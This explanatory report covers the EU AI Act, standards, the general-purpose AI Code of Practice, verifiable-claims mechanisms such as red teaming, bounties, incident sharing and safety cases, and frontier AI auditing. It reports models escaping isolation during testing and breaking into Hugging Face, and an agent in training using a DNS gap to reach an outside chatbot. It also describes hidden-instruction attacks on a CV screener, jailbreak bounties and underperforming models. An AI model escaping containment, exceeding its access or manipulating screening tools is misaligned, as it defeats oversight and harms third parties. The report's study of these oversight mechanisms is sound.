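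The employer must also follow the tool's instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the tool's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. The Act requires mainly public bodies, lenders and insurers to assess a tool's effects on fundamental rights, so a private employer does not normally have to do so.

### Why standards carry so much weight

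The legal requirements are general. Article 15, for instance, calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the CV tool agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 85% of applications, the maker and the authority could disagree about whether that is appropriate, who should sit on the panel, and how to count borderline cases.

European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, authorities must presume that a system that conforms to it also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity" only by showing where the system falls short of the law.

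The standard is voluntary, and providers can prove compliance another way. Few companies are likely to do so, because they would have to pay for the proof themselves and could not be sure that an authority would accept it. In practice, most engineers will therefore work from the standard.

Harmonised standards also affect who assesses biometric systems. Until there are harmonised standards or specifications adopted by the Commission, a provider must go to a notified body. Once the standards exist, a provider that applies them in full can assess its own system. Finishing the standards will therefore probably reduce outside scrutiny of biometric systems.

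### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The high-risk rules were due to apply to hiring tools from 2 August 2026, and providers risked having to prove compliance without a standard to follow. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would supervise providers.

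The EU responded by postponing the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the Parliament approved the amending regulation on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Sources differ on when the EU adopted it. The Parliament's briefing gives 29 May, but the Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates the regulation 8 July. The EU published it on 24 July, and it entered into force three days later.

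The Commission had earlier proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards. The final text sets fixed dates, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready. The European Union only instructs the Commission to ensure that supporting measures are in place in time.

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management and was approved in June 2026, according to the standards bodies' announcement, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as part of a broader suite and intended for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were still in development that month.

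EN 18286 should help the maker of the CV tool organise its work, and unlike ISO/IEC 42001 it was written for the Act. But exactly what legal protection it gives is debatable, because it addresses the management system that Article 17 requires, while the European Commission's request to the standards bodies described the presumption of conformity as covering Articles 9 to 15. With just under a year to go, the maker is still waiting for standards on how to measure bias and how accurate its tool should be.

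Another concession is that the high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The amending regulation clarifies that all identical units count as already on the market once the first is sold. If the maker sells one copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies in 2029 without a conformity assessment. A tool built on a language model will probably not stay unchanged that long, but the rule gives providers a reason to release early and to describe later changes as small. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

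### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the language model underneath the CV tool. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have mainly had to document their models, inform the companies that build on them, and respect copyright. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

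No harmonised standards exist for these duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for any. Companies can instead follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. It was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that follows the code can cite this as evidence of compliance, but gets no presumption of conformity.

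The safety chapter goes further than the Act on outside scrutiny. The Act requires these providers to evaluate their models but lets them do it alone. Signatories to the code also promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk before release. A company can skip this outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when it shows that the model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when it searched early and openly for a qualified evaluator and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in judging whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to the model for research on its risks after release.

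These terms are stricter than any the CV tool's maker faces, but they have significant exceptions. A developer that releases a new version every few months can often argue that each one resembles the last. Few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, so the second exception may not be rare either.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign still has the same legal duties, but has to show the Commission another way of meeting them.

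The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Four months of enforcement is too short for a contested case to have concluded, so nobody can yet tell how strictly the Commission will read the code's exceptions.

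The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If a frontier developer sold its own CV tool, the AI Office would normally supervise it, while a national authority would supervise the Leeds maker's tool. The AI Office must publish its decisions on such systems, including the company's name and any penalty, which would help future buyers.

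### Can providers be left to assess themselves?

Self-assessment is the most obvious target for critics. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) pointed out that almost all providers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance, and that even biometric systems could avoid outside assessment once standards existed. Their paper covered the first draft, but the final text kept both features.

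Unlike ALTAI, self-assessment under the Act has legal consequences. The maker signs a declaration, keeps a file that an authority can demand, and risks a fine if the tool does not comply. Much of EU product law works this way, including the rules for many toys and electrical goods. These consequences support the case for self-assessment, but less strongly for a CV tool than for a toy, because a buyer can see that a toy has broken, while most of a CV tool's mistakes stay hidden.

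The fines may not deter a small provider much. Fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies the limit is whichever is lower. A provider with a turnover of €10 million would therefore face a maximum fine of €300,000. If the authority investigated one provider in 50 each year and caught every fault it looked for, a provider of this size with a non-compliant tool would face an expected fine of at most €6,000 a year, which could easily be less than the cost of testing the tool properly. The turnover and inspection rate are invented, and an order to take the tool off the market would hurt the provider more than the fine. But deterrence depends heavily on the number of inspections, and authorities that member states were late to set up will probably not begin with many.

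One reason not to send every high-risk system to a notified body is capacity. The amending regulation lists the kinds of system for which an assessor can seek designation, and within Annex III it has codes only for biometrics, so no notified body for hiring tools can exist under the present rules. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III, but in doing so it must consider how well internal control has worked and whether enough assessors are available. It will have little evidence on how well internal control has worked until some time after December 2027.

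### Who decides what is fair enough?

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also argued that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC would do much of the real rule-making. Both are private organisations with long experience of machinery and electrical equipment but little experience of fundamental rights. Most civil-society groups, unlike companies, cannot afford to send staff to years of meetings.

This hardly matters for some subjects, such as the format of a log file, which engineers are the right people to decide. It matters more for fairness, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict, as in the earlier example of the two towns. Whoever writes one of those measures into a standard makes a political choice, and the presumption of conformity then gives that choice legal weight.

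*Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) describes three ways standards bodies could respond. They could answer the moral questions themselves, though they lack the democratic legitimacy to do so. They could write down what people already agree on, which leaves the hard questions to developers. Or they could require providers to run a minimum set of tests and publish the results, so that the people affected can judge. The third option is the most attractive for a buyer of the CV tool, who could see the pass rates and decide whether they were tolerable. It would do less for an individual applicant, who cannot choose a different tool.

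The process does have some safeguards. ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC, though national standards bodies cast the votes. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard that does not meet the law. The EU's highest court has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing some that had been available only for a fee. These safeguards address the complaint about secrecy better than the one about expertise. EN 18286 postpones the second issue, because a provider can have an excellent procedure for measuring bias before anyone has decided how much bias is acceptable.

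### Is acceptable risk the same as trustworthiness?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, argue that the EU came to treat an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. Article 9 supports this reading because it requires providers to reduce the remaining risks until they can judge them acceptable. They object that judging a risk acceptable depends on values, so experts and the public may disagree. They also object that a system either passes or fails under this approach, whereas trustworthiness comes in degrees and can change over time.

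They reviewed research on trust in the public sector's use of AI and found that trust depends on much more than the technology, including what people think of the institution that uses it. They conclude that the EU is overselling the Act, and that people could trust AI systems too much or too little. The experiments in which a label alone raised trust partly support this worry.

The EU could answer that a law has to regulate something authorities can check. They can examine a risk assessment, but could hardly fine a company for being insufficiently trustworthy. The Act also requires monitoring and the reassessment of modified systems, so a system that passes once is not approved permanently. This is a good defence of the rules, but it does little to justify the European Commission's claim that the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". For the CV tool, the Act ensures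 only that the maker has assessed the risks and signed a declaration that they are acceptable.

### The cost of compliance

Other critics think the Act already demands too much. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that it overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were "more cosmetic than real" because they postponed the problem without removing it. EU lawmakers partly agreed, writing in the amending regulation that delays in standards and national supervision had made the burden heavier than expected.

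Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system costing €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, which together is 5% to 9% of the system's cost. But a study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would need €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A large software company probably has most of such a system in place already. For the Leeds maker, with a turnover of €10 million, setup could cost 2% to 3% of a year's revenue, and a start-up with one product might not be able to afford it.

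The amendments let smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation. Their quality management can also be proportionate to their size, as long as it keeps the rigour that compliance requires. Raposo is right that the main duties in Articles 9 to 15 remain. Whether they are excessive depends on how many bad systems they prevent, which no one can measure until the duties apply. Requiring outside assessment would add to the cost, so critics who want it for hiring tools would have to show that it catches enough faults to justify the fee, or find someone other than small makers to pay for it.

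## The 2020 proposals for making developers' claims verifiable

The maker of the CV tool will have to sign a declaration under the AI Act, but a buyer will have little means of checking it. In April 2020, a year before the Commission proposed the Act, 59 researchers published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020). It called for developers to make claims that outsiders could check, and proposed ten mechanisms for producing the evidence. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI at the time and later led the 2026 proposal for auditing whole organisations.

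The project began with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, attended by 35 people from universities, companies and civil society. The original subject was trust in AI generally, but the authors later narrowed it to verifiable claims in response to reviewers' comments, to stay within their expertise.

"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" starts from the common complaint that ethics principles aren't binding, and adds that outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer follows its own. It compares this with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of technology, norms, laws and institutions rather than the manufacturer's publicity. The paper also argues that a developer that can't tell whether its competitors test their systems properly may fear that careful testing will only put it behind.

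Brundage and colleagues define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood of being true can be assessed using evidence and arguments. This is looser than "formal verification" in computer science, which means mathematical proof. Most claims about AI development can't be proved in that sense, only shown to be more or less likely.

An appendix to the 2020 report lists sample claims, which range from fairly precise to too vague to check. An outsider could check "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" by comparing a company's records of data use with its written protocols. A promise to act in line with society's interests provides no similar basis for checking. The report attributes the difficulty of checking claims partly to the complexity of AI, the number of firms involved and the speed of development, but suggests that vagueness, combined with how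 little developers publish, may matter most.

### Rewriting "our system is fair"

The maker of the CV tool could make its claim verifiable in steps:

1. "Our system is fair." No result could prove this false, because the maker can always choose another meaning of "fair".
2. "Our tool treats men and women equally." The claim now names the groups, but equal treatment could mean equal pass rates overall or equal pass rates among equally qualified people.
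3. "Our tool passes women at nearly the same rate as men." The maker has chosen a measure, though people could still argue over "nearly".
4. "The pass rate for women is at least 80% of the rate for men." This sets a threshold, but the maker could pick whichever version, employer or month looks best.
5. "From January to June 2026, across all 4,000 applications for graduate jobs that version 4 screened in the UK, the pass rate for women was at least 80% of the rate for men." A count can now prove the maker wrong.
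6. "Any assessor whom a customer appoints may examine the complete log of scores, and a ratio below 80% in that log refutes our claim." Added to the previous sentence, this tells a buyer what evidence would count and how to get it.

Suppose the log shows that 50% of 2,000 men and 41% of 2,000 women passed, a ratio of 82%. The claim about those six months is then true, because the count covers every application. Version 4's ratio for applicants in general is less certain. If the 4,000 were a random sample of future applicants, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying ratio would run from about 77% to 88%, so the tool could miss the floor next year even if nobody changed it. With 400 applications, the interval would run from 66% to 102%, and a buyer could infer very little from the claim about the tool's future ratio.

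The log must also record applicants' gender. If a third of them do not state it, the assessor cannot rule out that the missing data would change the result.

Precise claims have a drawback too, because they cover less. The final version doesn't address disabled applicants, or whether the women who passed were the best qualified. Brundage and colleagues recognise that narrow properties are easier to verify but that people usually care more about general ones. Even if the maker published twenty narrow claims, somebody would still have to judge whether they added up to fairness.

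### The ten mechanisms

The authors sorted their mechanisms by whether they work through institutions, software or hardware, and attached one recommendation to each.

| Kind | Mechanism | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Third-party auditing | A coalition should set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits |
| Institutional | Red team exercises | Developers should run them and share methods and tools |
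| Institutional | Bias and safety bounties | Developers should pilot them |
| Institutional | Sharing of AI incidents | Developers should share more, including through joint channels |
| Software | Audit trails (records of a system's development and use) | Standards bodies should develop requirements for safety-critical uses |
| Software | Interpretability (explaining how a model works inside) | Developers and funders should support research that helps with risk assessment and auditing |
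| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers should build, share and use tools for it, and measure them against common standards |
| Hardware | Secure hardware | Industry and academia should develop security features for AI chips, or agree on good practice |
| Hardware | Precise measurement of computing power | At least one laboratory should account for a single project in great detail |
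| Hardware | Computing power for academics | Government funders should pay for much more of it, so that academics can check industry's claims |

Third-party auditing has since moved from research into practice. For example, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which four outside organisations assess the company's models and safeguards. The other three institutional mechanisms have developed unevenly.

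### Red team exercises

In a red team exercise, people look for flaws in a system, a plan or an organisation by thinking and acting like attackers. For the CV tool, the maker might give five testers two weeks with version 4. They would first agree on what counts as a failure, such as an unqualified applicant getting a pass. They might then hide instructions in white text, paste the job advertisement into a CV, or change only the applicant's name. They would log every attempt so the maker could reproduce it, fix the fault and let them try again.

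An exercise like this can support a claim such as "five people with full access tried for two weeks and found three ways to raise a score, none of which works on version 5", but not the claim that the tool is secure. A buyer can use the first claim, especially if the testers confirm it.

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues thought few developers had the expertise for red teaming. They suggested a community of professional red teamers from several organisations, which would spread the cost and give small companies access to good testers. They left open how broad the group's work should be and how it would handle trade secrets. They also noted that testers who share methods might all overlook the same faults.

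The practice spread quickly. Companies included it in their commitments to the White House in 2023, and that August more than 2,000 people attacked models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission to the OECD, reports that more than 100 outside testers worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. They came from 29 countries, spoke 45 languages between them and had access to successive versions of the model for several months.

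These figures describe the effort put into testing. A buyer would also want to know what the testers found, what the company fixed and what remained, but the developer largely decides how much of that to publish. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues found that exercises differed widely in purpose, setting and what the organisers reported afterwards. They warned that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". That seems a fair criticism of how companies cite red teaming, but it applies less to red teaming itself, which does find faults.

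When a red team finds no failures, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose a model fails dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who held 1,000 random conversations would have a 90% chance of missing the failure, and they would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In a service that handles a million conversations a day, it would occur about 100 times daily. Good testers do much better than chance because they know where to look, but nobody can say how much better, so a failure rate can't be calculated from their results.

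Developers now use models to attack their own defences, which lets them make far more attempts. OpenAI has several of its strongest models work together to try to reach the internet from the closed environment where it trains new ones, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news summary of its safety measures. This is sensible, though models from the same developer may share blind spots, a concern the 2020 paper raised about human testers.

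Testing for dangerous abilities can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to target the company.

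### Bias and safety bounties

Unlike red teaming, which requires an invitation, a bounty programme is usually open to anyone. Software companies have long paid outsiders who report security bugs, and the total runs to many millions of dollars. The company publishes rules on which systems people may attack, what counts as a fault and how much it pays for each level of severity. If staff can reproduce a reported fault, they pay the finder and repair it. The company may later publish the details.

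Brundage and colleagues asked developers to try bounties for bias and safety problems. At the time, people who noticed bias in a product often had no better option than to complain to journalists or on social media. They expected these bounties to differ from those for ordinary bugs, because a programmer can usually fix a bug but there may be no ready fix for a biased model. The company may then be paying for information that it can only pass on to users. They also warned that poorly specified bounties could draw people into unhelpful work.

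Twitter ran the best-known trial in the summer of 2021. It released the code of an algorithm that cropped photographs for previews, and offered prizes of up to $3,500 for evidence that the algorithm caused harm. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, won by generating artificial faces and gradually altering them, which showed that the algorithm favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Other entrants showed that it tended to crop out people with white or grey hair, and that it favoured English text over Arabic.

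Twitter's researchers had already published work on race and gender bias, and within about a week outsiders found several other kinds. This is good evidence that the method can work, but weaker evidence that companies will use it on products they depend on, because Twitter had already begun to abandon automatic cropping. After the company changed hands in 2022, its new owner laid off almost all of the team that had run the contest.

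Later bounties from AI laboratories have focused on misuse instead of bias. They mostly pay for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak of a prototype safeguard. A universal jailbreak is one that works on a whole set of forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. In February 2025 the company opened a revised version of the safeguard to the public for a week. Four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

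The two rounds aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic changed the safeguard between them so that it would refuse fewer harmless requests. But a buyer who had read only the first result would have been too confident about the second version. An unclaimed bounty can mean that a system is strong, that the prize is too small, or that the right person has not tried yet.

Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that companies' terms of service deter independent research, because researchers who break them could lose their accounts or be sued. They asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the rules on disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and a larger group also proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover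 more than security, and a shared centre to pass reports on. Such a centre would help because one flaw often affects models from several developers.

These proposals would matter a good deal for the CV tool, because an outsider who suspects bias now has to test it by sending invented applications to real employers. This wastes recruiters' time and probably breaches the application website's terms. The maker could remove the problem by giving researchers a test account and a written promise not to sue, and it would have little to lose by doing so unless the tool is biased.

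### Sharing of incidents

Brundage and colleagues define an AI incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. Reports of incidents help outsiders ask better questions. For example, if a hiring tool were reported to reject everyone whose CV had two columns, employers with similar tools could test for the same fault.

A company that reports a fault in its product bears nearly all of the bad publicity, while the benefits go mostly to others, so companies tend to publish their successes instead. One 2020 proposal was to reduce the bad publicity by having a trusted third party collect reports under confidentiality agreements and remove the companies' names. Researchers would then look for patterns in the database. The drawback is that buyers would learn that a fault exists but not whose product has it.

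The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, had already started building an AI Incident Database from public information, and opened it to the public later in 2020. Volunteers and editors add cases, mostly from the press. In 2023, the OECD launched a monitor that automatically searches news articles for incidents. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report, counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. The count alone does not show whether AI became more dangerous, more common or more newsworthy.

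Both collections have a more basic weakness because they include only incidents that somebody noticed. When a chatbot insults a customer, people share screenshots and the press reports it, whereas a CV-screening tool's wrongful rejections mostly stay hidden.

Laws have begun to require incident reports. The AI Act requires them from makers of high-risk systems such as the CV tool, and the Code of Practice gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's version, signed that December, gives them 72 hours. Companies can combine much of this work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example,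 covers models under both the Californian and the EU rules.

These reports go to authorities, and the public will see only part of them. California plans to publish yearly summaries without names. Its definition also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a model that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone may fall outside it.

Voluntary disclosure can therefore still add information, and OpenAI's recent reports contain more detail than most. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the company's monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until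 1 October. It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone must first decide to give that order.

OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee nominate an incident for publication, and an internal safety group settles disagreements. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also wrote their own reports on the July break-in. Outside investigators can test a company's account of a known incident, but they cannot easily establish that there were no others. The 2020 paper acknowledged that showing that a company had disclosed every incident would need further mechanisms.

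Comparing companies by the incidents they disclose can be very misleading when the disclosures are incomplete. Suppose one developer has 15 incidents in a year and discloses 12, while another has 40 and discloses two. The first looks six times worse, though it had fewer than half as many incidents. If buyers punish disclosure, both companies will learn to disclose less. It is probably better for buyers to ask each developer how it looks for incidents, and to worry most about one that has never found any.

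### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. It is meant to connect test results, bounty reports and incident records, which on their own do not let a buyer judge whether a system is safe enough. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to aviation, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

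Brundage and colleagues drew on this tradition in 2020. They recommended a framework with three parts: claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. The same structure works for properties other than safety. For the CV tool, the top claim might be that version 4 will meet the 80% floor in an employer's next graduate round. Three smaller claims could support it:

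- Version 4 met the floor last year at three other firms. The evidence is their complete score logs.
- The employer's applicants resemble those firms' applicants. The evidence is a comparison of degrees, ages and types of job.
- If the ratio falls below 80% anyway, the employer will notice within a week and stop the tool. The evidence is a rehearsal in which somebody fed the system false results.

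The argument is that a tool that met the minimum with similar people will probably meet it again, and the alarm limits the damage if it doesn't. A critic can now see which claims to challenge. For example, if the other firms were hiring nurses and this employer wants engineers, the second claim is weak, however thorough the logs are.

Suppose a buyer gives each of the three claims a 90% chance of being true, and thinks the first two together would guarantee the result. If the claims are independent, there is a 0.81 probability that the first two are both true. The chance that the ratio falls below the floor and nobody notices is then at most 0.19 × 0.1, or about 2%. The real chance could be higher, because a maker careless enough to get one claim wrong has probably been careless with the others.

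*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes templates for AI-specific situations that older methods handle badly, including two that arise with hiring tools: models that change after the safety case is finished, and evaluations without a known right answer.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urged companies to produce and share safety cases for their most capable models, and urged governments to consider using them to check compliance with future rules. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

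Feakins and colleagues, who specialise in safety engineering, think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers build a safety case from the start of design until the product's retirement, whereas AI researchers have mostly written about whether a finished model is safe to release, and they tend to argue from tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout their development, and tests are only one part of the case. In one published outline of an AI safety case, a claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence was enough.

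A more general worry is "paper safety", where a company decides what to do and then writes a document to justify it. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar objection, arguing that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but Greenblatt is concerned about what companies will do under commercial pressure, which a better definition will not change.

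In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new abilities emerge unpredictably. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release.

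*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes how people inside the company should challenge a safety case under the September guidelines. Another member of the team writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

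This partly answers the complaint about timing, because the argument must exist before training continues. The written dissent is also an improvement on a document that only its supporters have read. But the dissenter and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, and they face the same pressure to keep up with competitors. The guidelines call for auditors to have enough access to check a safety case and for the company to publish its investigations of serious incidents, but they do not give the public the same access to the safety cases. Most outsiders must therefore take the developer's or its auditor's word that there is a safety case.

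The September leak shows how easily such an argument can fail. A safety case for that training run would probably have relied on the claim that models in training could not reach the internet. Red teaming might have supported that claim even though it was false. The monitoring did work, which is a good reason to base a safety case on more than one layer of defence. Extra layers cost money, though. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%.

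### What verification cannot do, and who proposed it

Brundage and colleagues presented verifiable claims as a partial solution. They accepted that some important claims cannot be verified and that people may not check the ones that can. For example, consumers who say they care about privacy still choose the convenient product. Brundage et al. also thought that consumers should not have to do the checking.

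Verification also does not give developers a reason to behave well. The maker of the CV tool could truthfully report a ratio of 60%, let an auditor confirm it, and keep selling to employers who only want a short list quickly. The people the tool rejects might know about this but lack the power to change it. For these reasons, the authors concluded that regulation would be needed to make developers provide evidence for important claims and to limit the use of AI where there are too few safeguards.

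Of the 2020 report's 59 authors, 15 listed OpenAI or Google as an affiliation. They included two of the five lead writers, and a third had done part of the work while at OpenAI. Both companies were among those whose claims the proposed mechanisms were supposed to test. The authors disclosed their affiliations and acknowledged gaps in participation, including that fewer than a third of the people at the workshop were women and that low-income communities were underrepresented. The report as a whole did not go through formal peer review.

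Employees of developers know which evidence exists and what it would cost to produce, so excluding them would have made the proposals less practical. But they might have avoided anything their employers would dislike, and the recommendations give that concern some support. Developers are asked to "pilot", "share" and "support research", and the only recommendation on auditing, probably the most intrusive of the ten mechanisms, is to form a task force. The only recommendation specifically for government is to provide funding, not to make rules. On the other hand, a group that wanted to protect its employers would be unlikely to have ended by calling for regulation, and several mechanisms were too immature in 2020 to be made compulsory.

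## How outside auditors examine an AI developer

For third-party audits, the 2020 report recommended only a task force. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described such audits in detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want auditors to check whether a frontier developer's claims about safety and security are true, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. To do this, the auditors would need to see a good deal of the company's confidential information.

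Few outside assessors had that kind of access when the proposal came out. Most could only use a model as any customer can. They could learn how it answered their questions, but not which other models the company was running, who had approved the release, or whether the published report omitted an unfavorable test result.

The proposal has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models, and from UL Solutions, a product-testing company. They know this work better than most people, but their employers would get more of it if the proposal succeeded.

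### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways an auditor can make an abstraction error, the mistake of judging a whole company by one part:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model. The public chatbot may be under tight control while staff use an internal version that has wider permissions.
- The settings change after the audit. The same model can become riskier if the company gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter.
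- Safe parts make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when other software splits the job into harmless-looking steps. The reverse also happens, since strong controls can make a worrying model fairly safe.
- The company guards its public service well but its secrets badly. A thief who copied the model weights could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

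Auditors should look at a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware matters partly because a large block of unexplained computing time might be an unannounced training run. Governance includes who wrote a document and under what pressure, which helps an auditor decide how far to believe it.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing, supports this argument. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught an incident that arose much earlier in development.

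The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; behaviour that neither the developer nor the user intended; information security failures; and harms that emerge from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered every incident that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This check is useful, but the database leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

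They left out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, so an auditor of the developer would not ask whether recruiters are forgetting how to read CVs. Auditors would also have little to measure companies against in the fourth category, because California's and New York's frontier AI laws do not cover it and company policies only partly cover it.

An audit of the developer also would not show an employer whether a CV tool built on the developer's model is fair. Brundage and colleagues say that other assessments have to cover particular uses. The employer would learn something about what the tool is built on, but would still need the pass rates.

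### Four levels of assurance

An audit could take a small team three weeks or several teams many years, and a reader of the summary might not know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
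| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, through queries, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities, do some red teaming, interview key staff | Anything the company hides; gaps between its documents and its practice |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Part of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of decisions and computing use; staff in several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests, look for models that underperform on purpose, compare policy with practice | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
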